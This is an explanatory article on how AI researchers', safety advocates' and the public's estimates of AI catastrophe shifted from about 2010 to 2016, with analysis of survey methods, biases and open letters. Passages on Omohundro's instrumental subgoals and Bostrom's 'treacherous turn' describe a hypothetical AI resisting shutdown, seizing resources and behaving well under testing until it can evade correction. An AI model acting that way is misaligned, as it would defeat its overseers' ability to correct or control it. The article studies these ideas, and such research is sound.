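# How Technically Literate Communities' Views on AI Catastrophe Changed, 2010 to 2026

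## Whose opinion is measured, and how

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death. People who understand the technology disagree widely about how likely one is, and researchers and pollsters have tried to find out where they disagree and whether that is changing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) lists surveys of AI experts from 2009, 2011 and 2012–13, and fairly regular ones from 2016. There are also polls of the general public, online forum archives and open letters. The record is patchy, and different people answered different questions.

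Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. "P(doom)" informally means a person's own probability that AI leads to such an outcome. Estimates can vary a good deal with the definition used. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict future events, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The median specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100, but only a 3% chance that it would cause extinction by then, according to the institute's research director in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

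### The claim

The worry is that machines may come to outperform people at nearly everything, including planning, persuasion and scientific research, and would act on whatever goals their training had produced. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, might fail. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the difficulty as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". If a system had the wrong goals and could outmanoeuvre the people trying to switch it off, they might not get another chance to correct it. Misuse could also do irreversible harm, because a system that does exactly what its user wants is still dangerous if the user wants an engineered virus or permanent control over a population.

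People can doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe for several reasons. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the less worried forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI progress to slow down, were more hopeful about alignment, and trusted regulation or collective action to keep risky systems out of use. Yet the less worried generalists expected advanced AI by 2060, and the tournament's specialists expected it by 2046. Someone who gives a low probability of catastrophe may therefore still expect very capable machines quite soon.

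Survey questions also do not always specify a single outcome. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Several of its questions concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Katja Grace, who leads the work, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents place on literal extinction. Some respondents mention other outcomes in written comments, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers worry about those more often than about extinction.

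### The groups

Authors at AI conferences are the easiest group to define, because most AI research appears at conferences rather than in journals and recent papers list who wrote them. For the 2023 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from five conferences and one journal. These people know how AI systems work, but they may not be able to predict how the systems will affect the world. Grace and colleagues warn that experts in AI research may lack general forecasting skill.

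Some AI company employees are also conference authors, since the companies publish research. But company employees also see models before release, and their income depends on how those models do. Pollsters have no public register of these employees to sample from, so much of what outsiders know of their views comes from interviews, posts and signed letters.

The AI safety community consists of people who work or organise to prevent AI catastrophe. Many of them joined because they already thought the danger was serious. Believing the risk is high is almost a condition of membership, so a high average estimate among them is little guide to what a neutral person would conclude from the same evidence.

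Programmers and forum members are a more loosely defined group of people who write software or follow the subject closely enough to argue about it on sites such as Hacker News and LessWrong. Their technical knowledge varies, and their views are on record mostly because they chose to write about them. The public is everyone else. Pollsters usually reach them through online panels, whose members answer questionnaires for a small payment.

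Calling people "experts" can obscure which of these groups they belong to. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. A commenter on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) quoted both figures from the full report. ESPAI's experts qualify by having published a paper. When the two sources disagree, part of the reason may be that they sampled different communities.

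### Four kinds of record

In probability surveys, respondents estimate a number, such as the percentage chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. These numbers are easy to average and compare across years, but they look more exact than the thinking behind them, since many respondents will never have put a figure on the matter before the survey.

Open-ended surveys let respondents answer in their own words. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, then sorted the replies into categories. Such a question shows whether people think of AI without a prompt, which a probability question about AI cannot do because it mentions AI. But the answers show only which risks a person ranks highest, not how likely they think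 each one is. A person who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity, but gives nuclear war, climate change and pandemics higher chances, will leave AI off the list. Another who thinks extinction close to impossible is still asked for three causes, and may name AI.

Forum text is plentiful and dated, and people wrote it without a researcher watching. It measures attention and tone but not belief, because a few prolific writers can fill a thread and readers who disagree may not reply. The number of comments that mention extinction may jump because more people fear it, because a film came out, or because more people are mocking the idea. Someone also has to interpret each comment. The tournament's participants wrote about a million words of argument, and Karger cautioned that the institute's account of those arguments reflected the judgement of the research assistants who summarised them.

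Signed statements, such as the two widely publicised open letters on AI safety of 2023, show who signed a particular text and when. They do not show what share of the people who received the text agreed with it, because organisers seldom publish how many declined or never saw it. Five hundred signatures would suggest near-consensus if six hundred people had received the text, but would suggest very little if fifty thousand had. A signature also does not show how likely the signer thinks catastrophe is, since someone who puts the probability at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% can sign the same sentence. Unlike anonymous surveys, signed statements let a reader follow a named person over the years and see whether that person's view changed.

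### Averages and turnover

Most reports of a probability survey give only one figure. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. When a minority gives very high answers, the mean rises well above the median. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI was 5% and the mean was 9%. The most common answer can differ from both. In earlier work on Americans' expectations of extinction from AI by 2100, Rethink Priorities found that the most common answer was around 1% and the median was around 15%, so a newspaper could truthfully report either figure.

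These figures can also change when different people answer, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 researchers answer a survey, and a year later 15 of those who said 1% have left the field. Fifteen newcomers replace them and all say 5%. The other 85 repeat their earlier answers.

| Answer | Respondents, first year | Respondents, second year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55 | 40 |
| 5% | 25 | 40 |
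| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| **Median** | 1% | 5% |
| **Mean** | 11.8% | 12.4% |

The median has risen fivefold, although nobody has changed their mind. The mean has hardly changed, because the 20 people at 50% contribute 10 of its points, and they stayed. Statisticians call this a composition effect, a change in a group's average that comes from people joining or leaving it. It can also hide a real change of opinion by keeping the average the same.

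ESPAI is vulnerable to this problem because it is a repeated cross-section, a survey that takes a new sample each time. It can show that the field's average view has shifted, but not that any individual's has. In 2023, AI Impacts widened its pool from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions, so the widening probably did not distort the results much. It is harder to rule out distortion from ordinary turnover in who publishes at each venue.

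A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly, so it can detect changes of mind directly. At Harvard in March 2026, 89 people gave estimates before and after a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their median probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters argued with each other for four months and could earn money for being persuasive. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views.

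Neither panel represents a wider population. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than most people, and a questionnaire at the end of an evening cannot show whether the effect lasted. Participants also dropped out of the tournament, at rates that a commenter on the announcement gave as 51% for the specialists and 19% for the superforecasters. Most of the evidence about change comes from repeated cross-sections of large groups and panels of small, unusual ones, and the two are hard to combine.

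### Who answers

Non-response bias is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. AI Impacts approached roughly 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% took part. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but would predict only about 10% for a mailing this large, so 15% is not a poor result. Still, without assumptions about the 85% who did not take part, the true median could be almost anything. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the published figures would be too high.

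AI Impacts has an interest in defending its own survey, but it offers checks that others can judge. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the AI safety community's share of respondents was probably not much higher than that. The most persuasive check is that among respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone.

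This is strong evidence that committed activists did not produce the 5%. It is weaker evidence against bias from researchers declining because they dislike such surveys or think the questions foolish. Grace knows of a few such cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested they made up roughly 10% of those who did not respond. Women also responded less often, at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often but gave higher estimates of the risk, so their absence would lower the result. Grace suggests paying some researchers much more than the usual $50 to better measure the remaining bias.

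### How the question is put

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question, and AI researchers show it too. In the 2016 survey, half the questions on timing fixed a probability and asked for a year, and half fixed a year and asked for a probability. The two formats are logically equivalent, yet *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that they drew different answers on every prediction. The gap remained in 2023, when AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents given fixed probabilities gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, while those given fixed years gave it an even chance within 34.

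Questions about catastrophe show something similar. In 2023, one random group of respondents estimated the probability that AI advances of any kind would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Another estimated the probability that *human inability to control* AI would cause it. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the possible causes, yet the second group's median was 10% and the first group's was 5%. Describing how the disaster could happen seems to have made it more believable.

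The largest framing effect in this literature comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, which accompanied its tournament. Bridget Williams and the institute note that the 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the tournament's figures. The institute then asked the same people to answer by filling in the X in "1 in X", and gave them a list of ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

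The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

The experiment changed both the answer format and the examples beside it, so it cannot show which caused the difference in answers. Readers of the institute's announcement suspected that the examples had lowered people's estimates. Follow-up work gives this some support. When the institute removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several respondents chose the lowest one left. Karger told 80,000 Hours that this might be poor calibration, or might be their way of saying that the risk is very small. The percentage format may also distort answers. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, wanted to sound optimistic about AI and human extinction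 and answered "maybe like 15%".

AI Impacts thinks the same weakness does not undermine AI researchers' answers. It argues that a researcher who really believed in a chance of one in a million would type 0% or 1% and would have no reason to type 5%. Many respondents gave figures of 10% or more, which are hard to read as imprecise versions of a tiny number. This argument is convincing. AI Impacts also points out that the respondents who had thought most about the subject gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of respondents who had thought least. This argument is weaker, since people who already fear a danger are more likely to spend time thinking about it. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, guessed that specialists with settled views and superforecasters would both shift less than the public had. The institute had not run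 the experiment on either group at the time of Karger's interview.

Some critics doubt that any format would help, because AI catastrophe has no base rate, meaning a known frequency like the one anyone can look up for lightning deaths. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reviews the comparisons that forecasters have tried, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and argues that none of them tells us anything about building superintelligent machines or losing control of them. This is an objection to using the numbers as forecasts, but they can still be used as a record of opinion if they are compared carefully. A 5% from one survey and a 2% from another may differ only because the questions were worded differently. If similar people are asked the same question in the same way a few years apart, the wording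 probably distorts both figures similarly, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

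## 2010 to 2014: a minority concern and the first expert polls

Around 2010, few AI researchers defended the idea that AI might destroy humanity. The clearest record of leading researchers' views comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists about two dozen participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Dietterich and Sebastian Thrun. They corresponded for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to deal with the risks of recombinant DNA.

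*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about large-scale loss of control of AI. The subgroup that considered the fear of losing control wanted to tell people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Even so, the panel supported more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. The New York Times covered the meeting under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" (quoted in the blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…*, 2009), which gave nearly the opposite impression of the panel's view.

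The panel was not a poll, and Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities, so "overall skepticism" could describe someone who put the probability at one in a million or someone who put it at 5%. Nobody on the list came from the organisations then warning of catastrophe. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings came from outside AI and that the panel found them too alarmist.

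### The memory of AI winters

AI researchers had reason to distrust dramatic forecasts because their own field had made so many. In a history of AI predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years. Concern about the risks of AI also predated 2010. When the same poll asked about an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs, about half of those who answered called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

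Funding fell soon after that poll. A critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to stop supporting AI research at all but two universities. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. In 1984 senior researchers warned at a panel discussion that inflated expectations could cause an "AI winter", a collapse in confidence and funding. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed three years later.

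Muehlhauser concluded that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. One search for published predictions found only three from 1971 to 1992. In 2006, at a conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never".

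A researcher who remembered this history could dismiss talk of an intelligence explosion without examining the argument for it. The failed predictions were a reasonable basis for doubting forecasts of when such machines would arrive, but they were much weaker evidence about what the machines would do if somebody eventually built them.

### The people who were worried

Most of the warnings came from a small, closely connected group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, gave both men an audience of programmers and students, who later answered the site's member surveys. *Potential risks from advanced artificial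 intelligence*, a mid-decade review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

Even sympathisers knew that warnings about AI sounded far-fetched. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* recalls its author's embarrassment at mentioning the Singularity Institute, whose name set off "insanity alarms". In 2011, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn warned a conference in Copenhagen that superior AIs would wipe people out. One listener, who did not know the topic well, wished in the blog post *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) for "something intelligent to tell him".

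Their argument had three main steps. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, took the first from the mathematician I. J. Good. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better one, which can design a better one still. If each round takes less time than the one before, machines could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone had time to react.

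The next step in the argument is that a more intelligent machine need not have kinder goals, because intelligence here means skill at achieving any goal. People care about one another because of their evolution and upbringing, and a machine has had neither. Its makers would have to specify what they value, and most goals they might write down would leave out something important. Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute put this on a slide for a 2013 AI conference as "generic motivations are unfriendly" and named the idea after Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

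Omohundro had worked out the remaining step in 2008, which is that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. A machine that is trying to prove theorems will prove fewer if someone switches it off or changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It will prove more with extra computers and electricity, so it has a reason to acquire them. The machine can therefore end up in conflict with people even if nobody programs in a survival instinct or hostility, and people will lose that conflict if the first step has also made the machine far more capable than they are.

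The first step drew the most doubt. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, told Tallinn in a published conversation (GiveWell, 2011) that he expected teams of humans and computers to surpass human ability in any given field, including the study of intelligence, before computers did so alone. If he was right, people would still be involved as the machines improved and would have some chance to notice a badly chosen goal. The other two steps would still hold, but the danger would come more slowly.

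The worried group did not regard catastrophe as certain. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the best guesses of participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 5% from superintelligent AI and 19% from any cause. The organisers left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

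### Polls at small conferences

*How long until human-level AI?* (Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at a March 2009 conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. All but four were doing AI research. Their median estimates gave a machine a 10% chance of passing the Turing test, by conversing well enough to seem human, by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The respondents disagreed strongly about which milestones would come first.

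The three also asked how likely a strongly negative outcome for humanity would be if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first machine to pass the test. Their magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), said that answers "diverged wildly". Four of the 21 respondents put the chance above 60% whoever built the machine. Some feared the machine itself, and others feared the people who would control it.

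The magazine article concluded that the belief that human-level AI was "just around the corner" was no longer fringe. The poll could not show that, because most people who travel to a conference on building AGI think it can be built. In 2006, a broader set of researchers had voted heavily the other way.

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute polled attendees at its conference on machine intelligence, and 35 people replied, about 41% of those present. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks". *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported median estimates of a 10% chance of such a machine by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. Many respondents put a lot of weight on both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes, so opinion was divided more within individuals than between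 camps. Sandberg and Bostrom called it an informal poll of a self-selected group. On average, respondents rated their earlier engagement with the subject as close to a minor research focus, and few AI researchers of the time had engaged with it that much.

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member, emailed questions to academics in 2011 and 2012 to try to reach beyond such conferences. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees, of whom 20 gave full numerical answers on timing, with an even chance of human-level AI by 2035, earlier than in either conference poll. Yet most seem to have found extinction implausible, even though Kruel asked them to suppose that someone had built self-modifying AI without proof that it was safe. Two AI researchers, Paul Cohen and Pat Hayes, answered "near zero" and "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Kruel changed his wording twice and told recipients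 that he was writing for LessWrong, so the answers are better read as individual testimony than as a survey.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, ran the largest poll of the period. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they wrote to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is an easier standard than AI Impacts' later one, which covers every task.

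They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of such a machine existing, assuming science continued without major disruption. They then told respondents to assume it would exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies (response rate) | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability, bad or extremely bad | Mean probability, extremely bad |
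|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| AGI conferences, Oxford, 2012 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

Across all respondents, the median estimates gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075. The average probability assigned to a bad outcome was 31%, which does not mean that 31% of experts expected one. Müller and Bostrom summarised it as a chance of "about one in three". But over two-thirds of the replies came from the two conference groups, and the average was only about one in five among the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors.

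Müller and Bostrom described this as a gap between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but they also noted that the vast majority of the AGI conference's participants did technical work. It might be more accurate to say that people who had attended a conference about the nature or future of machine minds were more worried than people surveyed because of their publications or membership of a professional body.

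The groups differed only modestly on when human-level machines would arrive, but much more on what would follow. Asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level, the AGI group gave a median of 90% and the most-cited authors 50%. The most-cited authors thus considered human-level AI plausible by mid-century but were less sure that it would lead to anything like an intelligence explosion.

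Their mean estimate of 8% for an existential catastrophe is close to the mean of 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome in AI Impacts' far larger survey ten years later. The match may be luck, since only 29 people responded and the question was different. Still, the 8% mean strongly suggests that mainstream researchers gave the danger some weight in 2013.

The results also depend on who chose to answer. Müller had organised the first conference, and his and Bostrom's institute hosted the second, so those participants knew who was asking. The letter to the most-cited authors named the book that would use the results, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which may have put sceptics off. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied,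 and three answered. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level machines earlier than their colleagues did, but three late answers are too few to show what the other 25 thought. The averages for timing also leave out anyone who ticked "never", as 28 respondents did for the 90% date, so the published 2075 is too early as a summary of everyone's view.

### *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) set out at length for academics a case whose main claims were already familiar to readers of LessWrong, and added several arguments that made the problem look harder. Bostrom considered routes to superhuman intelligence other than programming it directly, such as copying a human brain in software, so the case no longer rested on one technology. He also described a "treacherous turn". A weak system has a reason to behave well whatever its goals, since its makers would otherwise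 correct it or shut it down. That reason disappears once the system is strong enough to prevent that. Good behaviour during testing would therefore be poor evidence of safety, and the usual engineering method of trying something out and fixing the faults might fail.

Much of the book is about possible remedies. Bostrom separated methods that limit what a system can do, such as cutting it off from the outside world, from methods that shape its goals, and argued that each has serious weaknesses. In one of his examples, a machine whose only task is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, turns the solar system and everyone in it into computing hardware. He did not claim that any of this was close, and he thought the experts in his own poll had put too little probability on late dates for human-level AI.

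Some eminent scientists were already saying similar things. In May 2014 Stuart Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, warned in a newspaper article that creating AI might be the last big event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Russell had more standing among AI researchers than Bostrom because he had co-written the field's standard textbook.

Researchers trying to build general AI had more to lose from the book's conclusions. Ben Goertzel, who had helped run the 2009 poll, reviewed the book at length. Goertzel (2015) took Bostrom to be arguing in *Superintelligence* for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps for restricting it to a small set of government-approved researchers. Goertzel ran an AI company, so such rules would have applied to his own work.

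Selman thought opinion in the field had moved by then, though he did not attribute this to Bostrom. In slides from about five years after the AAAI panel, he described a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers", which he attributed mainly to machine perception beginning to work. Neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned, were recognising images and speech with the help of several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman wrote that more of his colleagues now saw human-level AI approaching, but that they had reached no consensus on what to do about it.

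## 2015 to 2021: open letters, deep learning and the first large survey

In late 2014 two famous people from outside AI research took up the warning. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, told an MIT symposium in October that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind, as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. In December, when a BBC interviewer asked Stephen Hawking about the software he used to speak, he replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Hawking, who was much better known than I. J. Good, was making Good's old argument. He expected such a machine to redesign itself faster and faster while slow biological evolution held people back, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

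Neither man was an AI researcher, as Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) complained. Over the next few years, conference and survey organisers tried to find out what AI researchers themselves thought.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, founded the year before to reduce extreme risks from technology, held a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel six years earlier, helped to organise it, along with the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. This time the people warning of catastrophe also attended. According to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and Selman spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky and DeepMind's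 Shane Legg were on its panel. The organisers kept the press out and forbade anyone to share a speaker's remarks without permission, so it is hard to tell whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

An open letter followed, and by 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. It later gathered more than 8,000 signatures. The signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that research on making it "robust and beneficial" was "both important and timely". Their closest description of the alignment problem was the phrase "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

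The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention extinction or superintelligence, and it contains no probabilities, dates or calls to slow down. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could sign it, as could people who thought they were wrong. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, signed, although Marginal Revolution quoted him as saying that the "popular dystopian vision of AI" confuses intelligence with autonomy. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed, although he often argued that AI systems would have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody built one in. The signatures therefore show that safety had become a respectable research topic, but they are very weak evidence of how many signatories feared a catastrophe.

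On 15 January Musk announced a $10 million donation for research grants in support of the letter's aims, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. That was about ten times the annual budget of either MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute.

Two years later the Future of Life Institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, and this time the participants endorsed a statement about existential risk. The organisers drafted a list of principles, had small groups revise it, and then polled everyone on each version. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. One of the principles, listed in the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), is that "catastrophic or existential risks" require planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Another is that AI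 systems that improve themselves recursively require strict safety measures.

The word "commensurate" leaves room for disagreement, because someone who expects a tiny impact can accept the principle and do almost nothing. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed but disliked what he saw as a hint that superhuman AI was coming soon. He called that a distraction from nearer problems such as job losses and terrorists using AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (training large, many-layered neural networks), said one of the greatest dangers was people using AI irresponsibly or maliciously.

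### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known objection of these years came from Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel and was now chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars".

Ng thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms from those then in use. He pointed out that machine translation systems had been trained on far more Chinese and English than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated worse than people who had seen a fraction as much. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but "I don't know how to productively work on that". He worried more about jobs. The following March he told a conference that he did not object to committees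 on the subject but did not want to be on one, as Fortune (2016) reported.

Stuart Russell answered him by name in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work. Russell also thought the comparison with Mars was misleading, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments were spending heavily to make AI more capable. He suggested comparing AI to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

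Russell was not predicting that such machines were close. In Scientific American, Russell wrote that there were probably "decades in which to plan".

The asteroid example shows why a distant problem may need attention early. It is less convincing as an argument that early research would be productive, because astronomers can measure an asteroid's path, while nobody in 2015 knew how a superhuman AI would work. Russell thought the danger came from giving any very capable machine a fixed objective, whatever algorithm it used, and that researchers could start on that problem immediately. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether anyone could usefully study the safety of machines that did not yet exist.

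### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016 Etzioni polled the fellows of AAAI, senior researchers honoured for their work. He asked when they thought the field would achieve superintelligence, which he defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", according to Inverse. He wrote to 193 fellows, and 80 replied. None chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% "never", according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

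Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. The headline was that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He complained that Bostrom relied on opinion surveys for his data on when human-level AI would arrive, and offered his own poll as a rebuttal. He argued that more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about threats, but Bostrom had. More than half of the most-cited researchers who answered Bostrom gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Bostrom's case also did not depend on advanced AI arriving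 soon. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

In his November response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the rest, but did not defend drawing conclusions about danger from predicted dates.

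Dafoe and Russell were right that the poll could not support its headline. The 25% who answered "never" do give Etzioni some support, because people who think superintelligence is impossible have no reason to fear it. But Bostrom's evidence about the most-cited researchers came from only 29 people, and neither side knew much about what AI researchers in general expected.

### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts had been collecting better evidence that summer. Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Dafoe and two colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation did not reveal the survey's subject, and each person received a random selection of the questions.

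The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, but the survey's dates are clearly uncertain. The team asked some respondents a nearly equivalent question, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 122 years. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with one from North America expected it in 74.

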